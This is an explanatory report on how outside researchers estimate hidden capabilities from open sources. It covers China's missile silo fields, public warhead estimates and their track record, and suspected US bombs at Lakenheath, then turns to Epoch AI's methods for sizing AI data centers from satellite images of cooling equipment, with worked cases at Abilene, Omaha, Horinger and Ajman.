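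Lewis and Eveleth were probably wrong in their early guess that the silos were for DF-41 missiles, which can carry several warheads. The Pentagon now refers to DF-31-class missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues assume carry one warhead each. In September 2025, China also paraded a canister marked "DF-31BJ", in which the J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

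### Why China built them

Lewis suspected a shell game, in which China would leave most of its silos empty but an attacker would have to target them all. The United States planned something similar in the late 1970s, when it proposed moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile. Lewis argued that China could dig silos far more cheaply than the United States could add warheads to destroy them. Eveleth was neutral. If China had copied the American ratio, its 320 silos would hold about 14 missiles. If the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 missiles is correct, China did not go that far, but it could still have filled only a third or half of the silos.

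The Pentagon instead thinks the silos, together with new early-warning satellites and radars, show that China wants to be able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. It also cites a December 2024 test in which China fired several ICBMs in quick succession. Kristensen and colleagues accept that China is practicing rapid launches but doubt that this proves a new policy. A country that feared a surprise attack might want the same equipment to disperse its forces and respond quickly in a crisis.

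China may have had other motives for building the new fields. They are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, which could reach all of China's older silos. More missiles would also have a better chance of getting through American missile defenses. Chinese leaders may also have decided that a great power needs a larger arsenal. Even a full count of loaded silos would not show why China built them, since most of these motives would lead it to fill them.

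### What US intelligence already knew

After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wrote that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along." This was true only in a general sense. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted that China would at least double its warhead stockpile within a decade, and in 2020 the Pentagon had written about the silos at Jilantai, but neither had told the public about a field at Yumen or Hami.

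Even so, the government probably knew. Its satellites are better than commercial ones, and the sites were large and in open desert. But this evidence is circumstantial, and no official has said publicly when American analysts first saw the sites. Good Authority also raises the possibility that China wanted outsiders to see the silos, since a shell game with missiles works only if the opponent knows about the silos. If so, the researchers found something China had made little effort to hide, and their success is weaker evidence of how they would fare against determined concealment.

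Publication made a larger difference for governments without spy satellites. On August 6, 2021, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the growth of China's arsenal at a meeting of foreign ministers from Southeast Asia and other countries. The ministers could look at published images of the silos instead of relying only on his word, which they could not have done five weeks earlier. The Federation soon put interactive maps online that showed construction over time. The Pentagon's annual report did not give the location and layout of the three fields until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

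Knowing the locations also spared other states the cost of a search. At $15 per square kilometer, a sharp image of ten square kilometers around one silo would cost $150, while imaging 100,000 square kilometers of desert once would cost $1.5 million. The researchers avoided that expense because Planet, an American company, already photographed the whole area routinely and supplied them with images. They therefore depended on Planet, which has since limited access to images of another region. Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites showed the roads and turbines at Yumen, but the analyst who used their images did not regard radar as a substitute for the optical images that had revealed the silos.

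### What followed

In Washington, the findings strengthened the case for more weapons. Republicans in Congress said the findings showed that the United States had to modernize its nuclear forces faster, and the head of Strategic Command called China's buildup a "strategic breakout." The Federation argued instead that more American weapons could lead China to build even more, and urged the United States to offer limits on its missile defenses in exchange for limits on Chinese forces. The State Department invited Beijing to talks on reducing the risk of an arms race, but the Pentagon reported in 2025 that China still had "no appetite" for them.

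Countries without nuclear weapons could appeal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its members, in vague terms, to pursue negotiations in good faith to end the arms race. The Federation found it hard to see how China could reconcile nearly 250 new silos with that obligation, but conceded that the treaty does not explicitly forbid a nuclear power to enlarge its arsenal. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that in its November 2025 arms control white paper, China did not acknowledge the buildup and repeated that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

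China continued building, completing underground complexes beside the Hami field in 2022 and 2023 and starting to tunnel into a mountain at Yumen in early 2025. In *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) used new satellite images to identify more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers or air defense batteries might use, along with bunkers and communications sites.

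China has become slightly more open about its missile tests. Before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, it notified the United States, France and some other countries, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to the launch site. No evidence connects these notifications to the silo discoveries.

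## Public estimates of nuclear arsenals and how states without weapons use them

A count of silos does not show how many warheads a country has. China and most other nuclear-armed states have never published that number, so diplomats and journalists rely mainly on estimates by a few private researchers. The best known appear in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has run since 1987. Robert Norris, who helped uncover the secret American tests, wrote it for many years, and Kristensen's team at the Federation of American Scientists writes it now.

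The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes similar estimates in its yearbook. It put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The SIPRI chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), shares its lead authors with the Notebook, and its tables summarize the Notebook's findings. A diplomat who finds the same figure in both publications therefore does not have two independent estimates.

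### From launchers to warheads

Kristensen and colleagues use government statements and budgets, news reports, other analysts' work and commercial satellite images. They also talk privately with officials when they can. They usually start with launchers, because a missile truck or a submarine is much easier to see than a warhead. The basic calculation is

warheads = launchers × share with a nuclear role × warheads per launcher.

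China's military builds its bases to standard layouts, which helps the researchers estimate the first number. The garages at DF-41 bases suggest that China has about 28 launchers for that missile. The researchers can learn little about the other two numbers from images, so they rely on official statements, missile parades and their own judgment.

The table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how these assumptions add up:

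| System | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | One in three has a nuclear role | 100 |
| DF-5A and DF-5C ICBMs | 11 | One warhead each | 11 |
| DF-5B ICBM | 12 | Five warheads each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | One warhead each | 104 |
| DF-31B ICBM in the new silo fields | 320 | China has made about half the warheads | 150 |
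| DF-41 mobile ICBM | 28 | Three warheads each | 84 |
| JL-3 missile on six submarines | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | One warhead each | 20 |
| Total | 867 | | 601 |

The researchers then add 19 warheads that China has probably made for missiles it has yet to field, which brings the total to 620.

Small changes in the assumptions change this total considerably. The researchers think a DF-41 can carry at most three warheads. If each carried only one, the estimate for China would fall by 56 warheads. If half of the DF-26 launchers, rather than a third, had a nuclear role, it would rise by 50.

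The silos are the largest source of uncertainty. Kristensen and colleagues include 150 warheads for the silo fields and 19 extra ones to match the Pentagon's figure, which is in the "low 600s." Without these 169 warheads, the total is 451, so more than a quarter of their estimate depends on a statement by the US government. Private remarks by American officials also helped persuade the researchers that China may keep up to 34 warheads on missiles in peacetime.

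Estimates of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that a warhead needs, provide a separate check on arsenal estimates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this is enough for about 1,000 warheads. That figure sets a rough upper limit on estimates of China's arsenal, but it doesn't show how many warheads China has built.

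The same kind of analysis lets outsiders examine official forecasts. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues found that the projection seemed to simply extend the recent growth rate, although an arsenal that large would need new fissile material. The Pentagon dropped the 2035 projection from its next three reports but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

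### Comparing the estimates with official figures

The United States has sometimes declassified the size of its stockpile, which lets outsiders check their estimates. In May 2010 it disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that Kristensen and Norris were then about to publish an estimate of 5,100. That estimate was off by only 13 warheads, though the evidence for it is a colleague's account of a figure that was still unpublished at the time of the disclosure.

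Two later disclosures allow cleaner tests of the Notebook's estimates. In October 2021 the State Department announced that the stockpile was 3,750 warheads in September 2020. The Notebook had estimated 3,800 at the start of 2021, an error of 1.3 percent. In July 2024 the government disclosed a figure of 3,748 for September 2023. The Notebook's estimate was 3,708, an error of 1.1 percent.

These results make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The US government had released a stockpile figure every year up to 2017, so by 2021 the researchers only had to estimate a few years of slow change. The United States also publishes detailed budgets and testimony about its nuclear forces. And a correct total can hide errors that cancel out, such as counting too many bombs and too few missile warheads.

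The record on China is weaker. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists announced that China had some 200 warheads, only half as many as previously thought. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number of operational warheads in the "low 200s," while SIPRI estimated the whole stockpile at 320. Different definitions may explain part of that gap, but nobody outside the Chinese government could say which number was closer to the truth.

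Intelligence agencies have also been wrong. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon later reported.

Other critics think the private researchers underestimate China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, cites work by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang to argue that the Federation and others have understated how advanced Chinese warheads are. The criticism is about the quality of the weapons more than their number. Kristensen and colleagues now use Zhang's estimates of explosive yields.

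### The estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, and his students at Georgetown University spent three years studying the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. They read Chinese military publications and blogs, looked at satellite images and watched a television drama about missile troops. Chinese state media had said that the tunnels ran for about 5,000 kilometers. In 2011 they suggested that such a network might hold as many as 3,000 warheads, when most estimates were between 80 and 400.

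Karber presented 3,000 as a possibility and said that nobody outside China really knew the number. The tunnels were real, and analysts who had paid them little attention learned something from his students' work. The mistake was inferring the number of warheads from the length of the tunnels. China uses tunnels to protect launchers, crews, command posts and conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. A country with few nuclear missiles also has a strong reason to dig many tunnels, since it needs most of those missiles to survive a first strike. A long network is therefore as compatible with 200 warheads as with 3,000.

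The main objection to the figure of 3,000 warheads was that China had too little fissile material. China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the 1980s, so its stock in 2011 cannot have been much larger than the 2.9 tonnes estimated in 2023. Divided among 3,000 warheads, that is less than one kilogram each. Analysts commonly assume that a simple design needs about four kilograms, so 2.9 tonnes would be enough for about 725 warheads. More efficient designs would allow more, but hardly four times as many.

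Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the study's warhead numbers to essays posted to an internet discussion group in 1995. The Notebook warns about this problem, in which reports repeat one another's estimates until a weak figure seems well established.

General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, also rejected the high estimate in 2012 and said that China had several hundred warheads. The estimate of 3,000 was about 15 times the Pentagon's 2020 figure. The study still led Congress to order Strategic Command to report on the tunnels and on how the United States could attack them.

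Karber's students used much the same kinds of material as the researchers who found the silo fields. The silo researchers could check their interpretation when the domes came off, but nobody could look inside the tunnels. The only available checks on the students' estimate were indirect, such as the amount of plutonium and the number of launchers, and these pointed to a much smaller arsenal.

### American bombs at Lakenheath

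Open sources can also expose the nuclear activities of Western governments. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear bombs at RAF Lakenheath, a British air base in Suffolk that the US Air Force uses. Neither government normally says where nuclear weapons are, but Kristensen reported in 2008 that the United States had removed the bombs.

The first sign that American nuclear weapons might return to Lakenheath was a line in a US budget. *Lakenheath Air Base Added To Nuclear Weapons Storage Site Upgrades* (2022), from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the base had joined a list of nuclear storage sites due for upgrades. The Federation thought it would be odd if Washington planned to send additional bombs to Europe. Later budgets mentioned a "surety mission" at Lakenheath. The US military uses "surety" to mean keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure.

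The Pentagon then removed country names from this part of its budget request. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the change came after the government had refused to declassify warhead numbers that it used to release. No evidence shows that the Lakenheath finding caused the removal, but the removal made it harder to produce another finding of this kind.

Planning applications were another source. British law required the Ministry of Defence's property arm to apply to West Suffolk Council to build a fence on the base, and the council publishes applications and their blueprints. In February 2025 the property arm applied to fence an area containing ten aircraft shelters, and satellite images showed matching construction.

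On July 17, 2025, analysts tracked a C-17 transport plane from Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, where the US Air Force has a nuclear weapons depot, to Lakenheath. The plane belonged to a unit that carries nuclear weapons, and its route avoided the airspace of other countries. Security at the base was unusually tight. A similar flight followed on July 23.

People who followed these flights disagree about what was on board. Nukewatch UK campaigners watched the first plane land and concluded in *How the US Air Force brought nuclear weapons to Lakenheath air base* that it had delivered bombs. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, agreed in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*. He thought Washington had deliberately let people see the flights as a signal.

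Kristensen's team is less sure. *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites budget papers in which the Air Force says the base cannot take on the mission without a permanent barrier around 22 shelters and a new command post. Work on the command post will not begin until August 2027 and should end in July 2031. It would be strange for the Air Force to bring in bombs before meeting its own security requirements, although it may have made temporary arrangements. The flights are good evidence that something sensitive arrived, but nobody outside the two governments has seen a bomb there.

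The deployment remains unconfirmed. *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (McDowall and Kristensen, 2026), published on November 5, used new images to show that builders were extending the fence at Lakenheath from ten shelters to 22. This matches the American budget and a second British planning application, from January 2026. Each shelter has an underground vault for bombs. When the fence is complete, Lakenheath will have one more protected shelter than Incirlik in Turkey, which McDowall and Kristensen call Europe's largest storage site for American bombs over the past two decades.

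The number of storage vaults shows how many weapons a base could hold, but the actual number may be much smaller. A vault of this type can hold up to four bombs, so a base with 22 vaults could hold 88. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has only about 100 tactical bombs in all of Europe.

The findings have made official assurances harder to believe. In 2021 NATO's secretary general said that the alliance had no plans to station nuclear weapons in any additional countries, and in 2023 its head of nuclear policy said there was no need to move them. Britain has since announced that it will buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. But researchers found the Lakenheath project largely because the United States and Britain publish budgets and planning applications, and China publishes nothing comparable about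 Hami.

### What ended with New START

Until recently, outside estimates of the two largest arsenals could draw on treaty data. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures on their warheads, missiles and bombers, and the public could see the totals. Officials learned much more, including where individual missiles were and when they moved. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year and check how many warheads were on a particular missile.

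Most verification under New START had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the United States stopped sharing its own data in response. The treaty's expiry ended its limits on nuclear forces and the legal duty to resume exchanging data.

Satellite images can replace some of what was lost. Researchers can still see new silos, bomber bases and submarines, and they would probably notice a large construction program. But they can't see how many warheads a missile carries, and Russia or the United States could exceed the old limit fastest by putting more warheads on existing missiles, which requires little or no construction.

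Estimates of Russia's arsenal now depend heavily on judgment. SIPRI (2026) raised its estimate of deployed Russian warheads from 1,718 to 1,796 in a year. Kristensen and Korda attribute most of the year's worldwide rise in deployed warheads to a reassessment of Russian forces, so the increase of 78 doesn't mean that anyone saw Russia deploy that many more. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said Russia's total stockpile was about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400, and a third country has no way to determine which estimate is right.

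Britain's arsenal has also become harder to check. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many it has. SIPRI still lists 225 for Britain.

### What states without nuclear weapons have done with the numbers

According to Korda, diplomats have said that outside estimates let them talk more productively with other countries without revealing their own secrets. An official who knows a classified figure can discuss the Notebook's figure instead. A government with no intelligence on the subject may have no other figure to use. Korda helps produce these estimates, so he is not neutral, but the claim is plausible.

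States' use of the estimates in formal diplomacy is harder to document. The main forum is the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which normally meets every five years. Any delegate who gives a world total there must be using an estimate, since most nuclear-armed states publish no figure, and the estimate most likely comes from Kristensen's team. But citing a round number in a speech is a weak use of the estimates, because a world total does not show whether a particular government has broken a promise.

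Non-nuclear states have mainly asked for official figures. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), most proposals would have the five recognized nuclear powers report regularly on their arsenals, policies and progress toward disarmament. The European Union submitted one proposal, and Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland jointly submitted another. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of 12 states, submitted *Enhancing transparency for nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and strengthening accountability* (2025). Its members include Germany, the Netherlands and Turkey, which are widely believed to host American nuclear bombs but do not officially confirm it.

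States without nuclear weapons have reason to want nuclear powers to report their own numbers, even when good outside estimates exist. A nuclear power can dismiss an NGO's figure or ignore it, as China did with the silos. If it has reported a number itself, other governments can ask why the number has gone up.

The proposals have a good deal of support. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that 58 states backed an Irish statement on transparency and accountability at a preparatory meeting in 2025. The proposals have achieved much less. The 2010 review conference persuaded the five nuclear powers to start submitting national reports, but in their first reports Russia and China gave no warhead totals. In 2023 a working group on improving the review process failed to agree on recommendations, mainly because of disagreement over transparency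 and accountability. China submitted a report to the 2026 conference, but it described only in general terms how it keeps its nuclear forces on alert.

The 2026 conference ended in New York on May 22 without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. Agreement would have given the non-nuclear states little. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the Arms Control Association, an American group that favors disarmament, says the five nuclear powers forced the removal of any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue." Kimball, who directs the association, accused them of intimidating non-nuclear states to get their way.

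The American delegation wanted the conference to concentrate on China's nuclear buildup. Private researchers had made the buildup visible to every government there, but the United States was among those best placed to use this information. Its stockpile held about six times as many warheads as China's.

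## Finding and measuring AI data centers from satellite images

Analysts estimate the capacity of AI data centers by counting cooling units and working out the number of chips, much as they estimate nuclear arsenals by counting missile launchers and working out the number of warheads. The main public effort, Epoch AI's database, opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Including cooling and other overheads, these sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

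Companies usually announce their largest data centers but are less open about how many chips are inside, when each building starts operating, and who rents the capacity.

### How researchers find and recognize a site

Most discoveries begin with public information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. For example, the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Once the researchers knew the county, they searched it in Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A search for one data center sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

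An AI data center can look like a warehouse or factory from above, so the researchers look for three features together:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, which are mostly diesel and stand in a row beside the building.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations are usually open gray slabs covered in equipment and cables, but Chinese ones are often inside a building.

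The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also warns that a substation next to a data center may serve something else.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires much sharper images. A fan 5.5 meters across is about 18 pixels wide at 30-centimeter resolution, but half a pixel wide at Sentinel-2's ten meters. Epoch AI also uses some video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is running.

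Permits provide some of the information that satellite images don't. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total output is a clue to the site's capacity, though the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

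### From cooling units to chips

Computing equipment turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The researchers count the units in an image and calculate

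IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, they use

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless they have better evidence, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

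They then estimate the number of chips:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

Server overhead covers the memory, ordinary processors and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which they set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 system, the two multiply to 1.74. If a company has disclosed its number of chips, the researchers can work in the other direction:

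IT power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead.

They trust this second method more, but they seldom have the information for it.

The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

performance = chips × peak operations per second per chip

H100e = performance / (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The divisor is an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

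The images help mainly with the first formula. The researchers usually infer which chips a building holds from estimates of what its owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s.

### Omaha and Abilene

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate. Each has two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. The model gives about 30 megawatts (MW) per tower, or 210.5 MW in all. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

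144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than one percent. This is good evidence that the model can estimate a cooling tower's size, but it does not show how much power the computers use. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between about 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100e. It also names Google DeepMind as a user of the site, but labels this speculative.

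Stargate Abilene in Texas has eight buildings, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI found six sources for the total facility power of each building, including company reports and its own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives an IT power of 103 MW per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. Nvidia rates the chips in its GB200 system at up to 1,200 watts each, so

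chips = 103,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,300.

Epoch AI uses a figure of 50,000 chips per building. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each building has about 127,000 H100 equivalents, and all eight buildings together have about 1,019,000. Choosing the lowest or highest of the six power figures would have given about 47,000 or 64,000 chips per building.

The close match is less impressive than it looks because Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already published figures for the site's power and number of chips, including 103 MW per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six buildings totaling 618 MW had been delivered to the customer, which is exactly 103 MW each. The companies' statements are therefore consistent with one another, and the visible equipment makes them plausible. An outsider with only the images would have had a much wider range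 of estimates.

The images were more useful for tracking progress. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the first phase, two buildings, was "live". An image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as live until December. By March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above, but few cars were parked there. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, roughly the capacity of two buildings. A finished exterior may therefore be poor evidence that the chips inside are working.

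The total of 1,019,000 H100e also includes two buildings that nobody had confirmed were running. Epoch AI's latest image was from July, and Oracle had given no opening date. Epoch AI assumed that the buildings opened on November 1 because Building 3 had taken seven months to go from a similar stage to operation. Earlier forecasts for Abilene proved somewhat optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, but only six were ready by September.

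### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because there are fewer public documents about it. Huawei itself announced the site, so the task was to measure it rather than find it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction from October 2023, when crews began clearing land in three zones after an official ceremony. Only the western and southern zones later received enough cooling equipment to suggest AI computing. By February 2025, the structure of Building 1, in the west, was finished, and Building 4, in the south, lacked only some cooling towers.

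An image from June 11, 2025 showed colored streaks over some of Building 1's fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan can leave such streaks. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating and estimated that the site had 42 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100e. In March 2026, Building 1's towers seemed to have water vapor above them. Building 4 had its towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 12, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to 87 MW and 41,000 H100e. On August 18, Building 5's fans were also turning, and Epoch AI raised the estimate to 170 MW and 81,000 H100e.

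The images support the order and approximate timing of these steps, but the figure of 170 MW also depends on an assumption about how many racks are in use. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that four densely cooled buildings have a capacity of 286 MW and that three of them are operating. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone. This gives 217 MW for four buildings, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once Building 2 opens.

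The 170 MW figure therefore depends on about a quarter of the racks being empty. Satellite images cannot show whether they are, and the zone-wide average may not apply to Huawei. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three operating buildings would use about 224 MW and hold roughly 107,000 H100e.

The chip count also depends on Huawei's chip sales, from which the researchers inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka. Huawei reports that a 910C is 76 percent as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs alone are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. To check the power estimate, the researchers also looked at the substation, which can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. The cooling-based estimate of 286 MW falls between them, so it is plausible, but those two figures are too far apart to confirm it closely.

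The forecasts rely even more on official statements. A local government announced in September that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers, so it expects the building to open in late December 2026. Its forecast for Building 6, which it expects to open in early 2028, starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips. With both buildings open, the site would have 141,000 H100e.

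On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data center and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The 7 percent figure is consistent with the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI had listed for Colossus 2 since July. Later in November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Even if Horinger held twice as many chips as estimated, it would still be far smaller, with less than 15 percent of the July figure for Colossus 2.

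Comparing two sites is still a poor way to compare two countries. Horinger isn't the largest Chinese site in the database. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another data center in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of power and 123,000 H100 equivalents, but lists its chips as only "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that would mean between 121 and 238 MW. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. In the two cases where the true cooling capacity was known, the model was almost exactly right.

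These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger at first, and the researchers then tuned the model partly to fit the same reference data, so it may be less accurate for other sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it, though the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the calculations for xAI's older Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

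Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Both have fans on top, but a tower removes far more heat for its size. They noticed the mistake because the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that small, and they later learned what the equipment was. If the error had only doubled the estimated capacity of an unfamiliar building, they might have accepted the result as correct.

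The model does not suit some buildings at all. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

A correct power estimate can still lead to a wrong compute estimate, as the following comparison shows. The last column divides each site's H100e by its IT power.

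| Site | Estimated chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. If Huawei had filled Horinger with the chips used at Abilene, the site would have about 210,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000, but it might look the same in satellite images. An analyst who is wrong about the chips can therefore make a bigger error in estimating compute than one who is wrong about the power.

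### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, a year before the database opened, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised doubts about both chips and power. The Federation of American Scientists, which defends the use of images, notes that a picture of a building's foundations taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the building will hold.

Later work has partly answered the objection about power. Researchers can now often estimate how much power a site can use, but not how much it actually uses. Epoch AI says data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. The objection about the number and type of chips largely stands, since the estimates for Abilene and Horinger needed information from companies or chip sales. The Federation is not an independent judge of the method, because the person who wrote its study had worked on the database.

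Its case for using images to check construction is stronger, and uses the example of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the regional company Khazna announced in October 2024. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and said it had broken ground by October 15. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, confirming this.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. Crews could hardly have finished them and put up all the steel in 18 days, and images from May and June showed foundation work still going on. The kind of steelwork the announcement seemed to describe was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but considers the announcement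 optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule.

Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In the April announcement, it said it would complete the initial phase in December 2026. The images made the later date far more believable.

The Ajman study relied on free images, so almost any government could have done the same check. But it examined a known site whose owner had exaggerated its progress. A state worried about a breach of an AI agreement would more likely need to catch a company or government building more than it admitted. Images of gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site came closer to that kind of check, because outsiders could count the turbines and compare the total with the number set in a permit.

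### What the database leaves out

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales. The wide interval matters to anyone looking for undeclared capacity, because across it the capacity missing from the database ranges from about a quarter of the capacity in it to more than twice as much.

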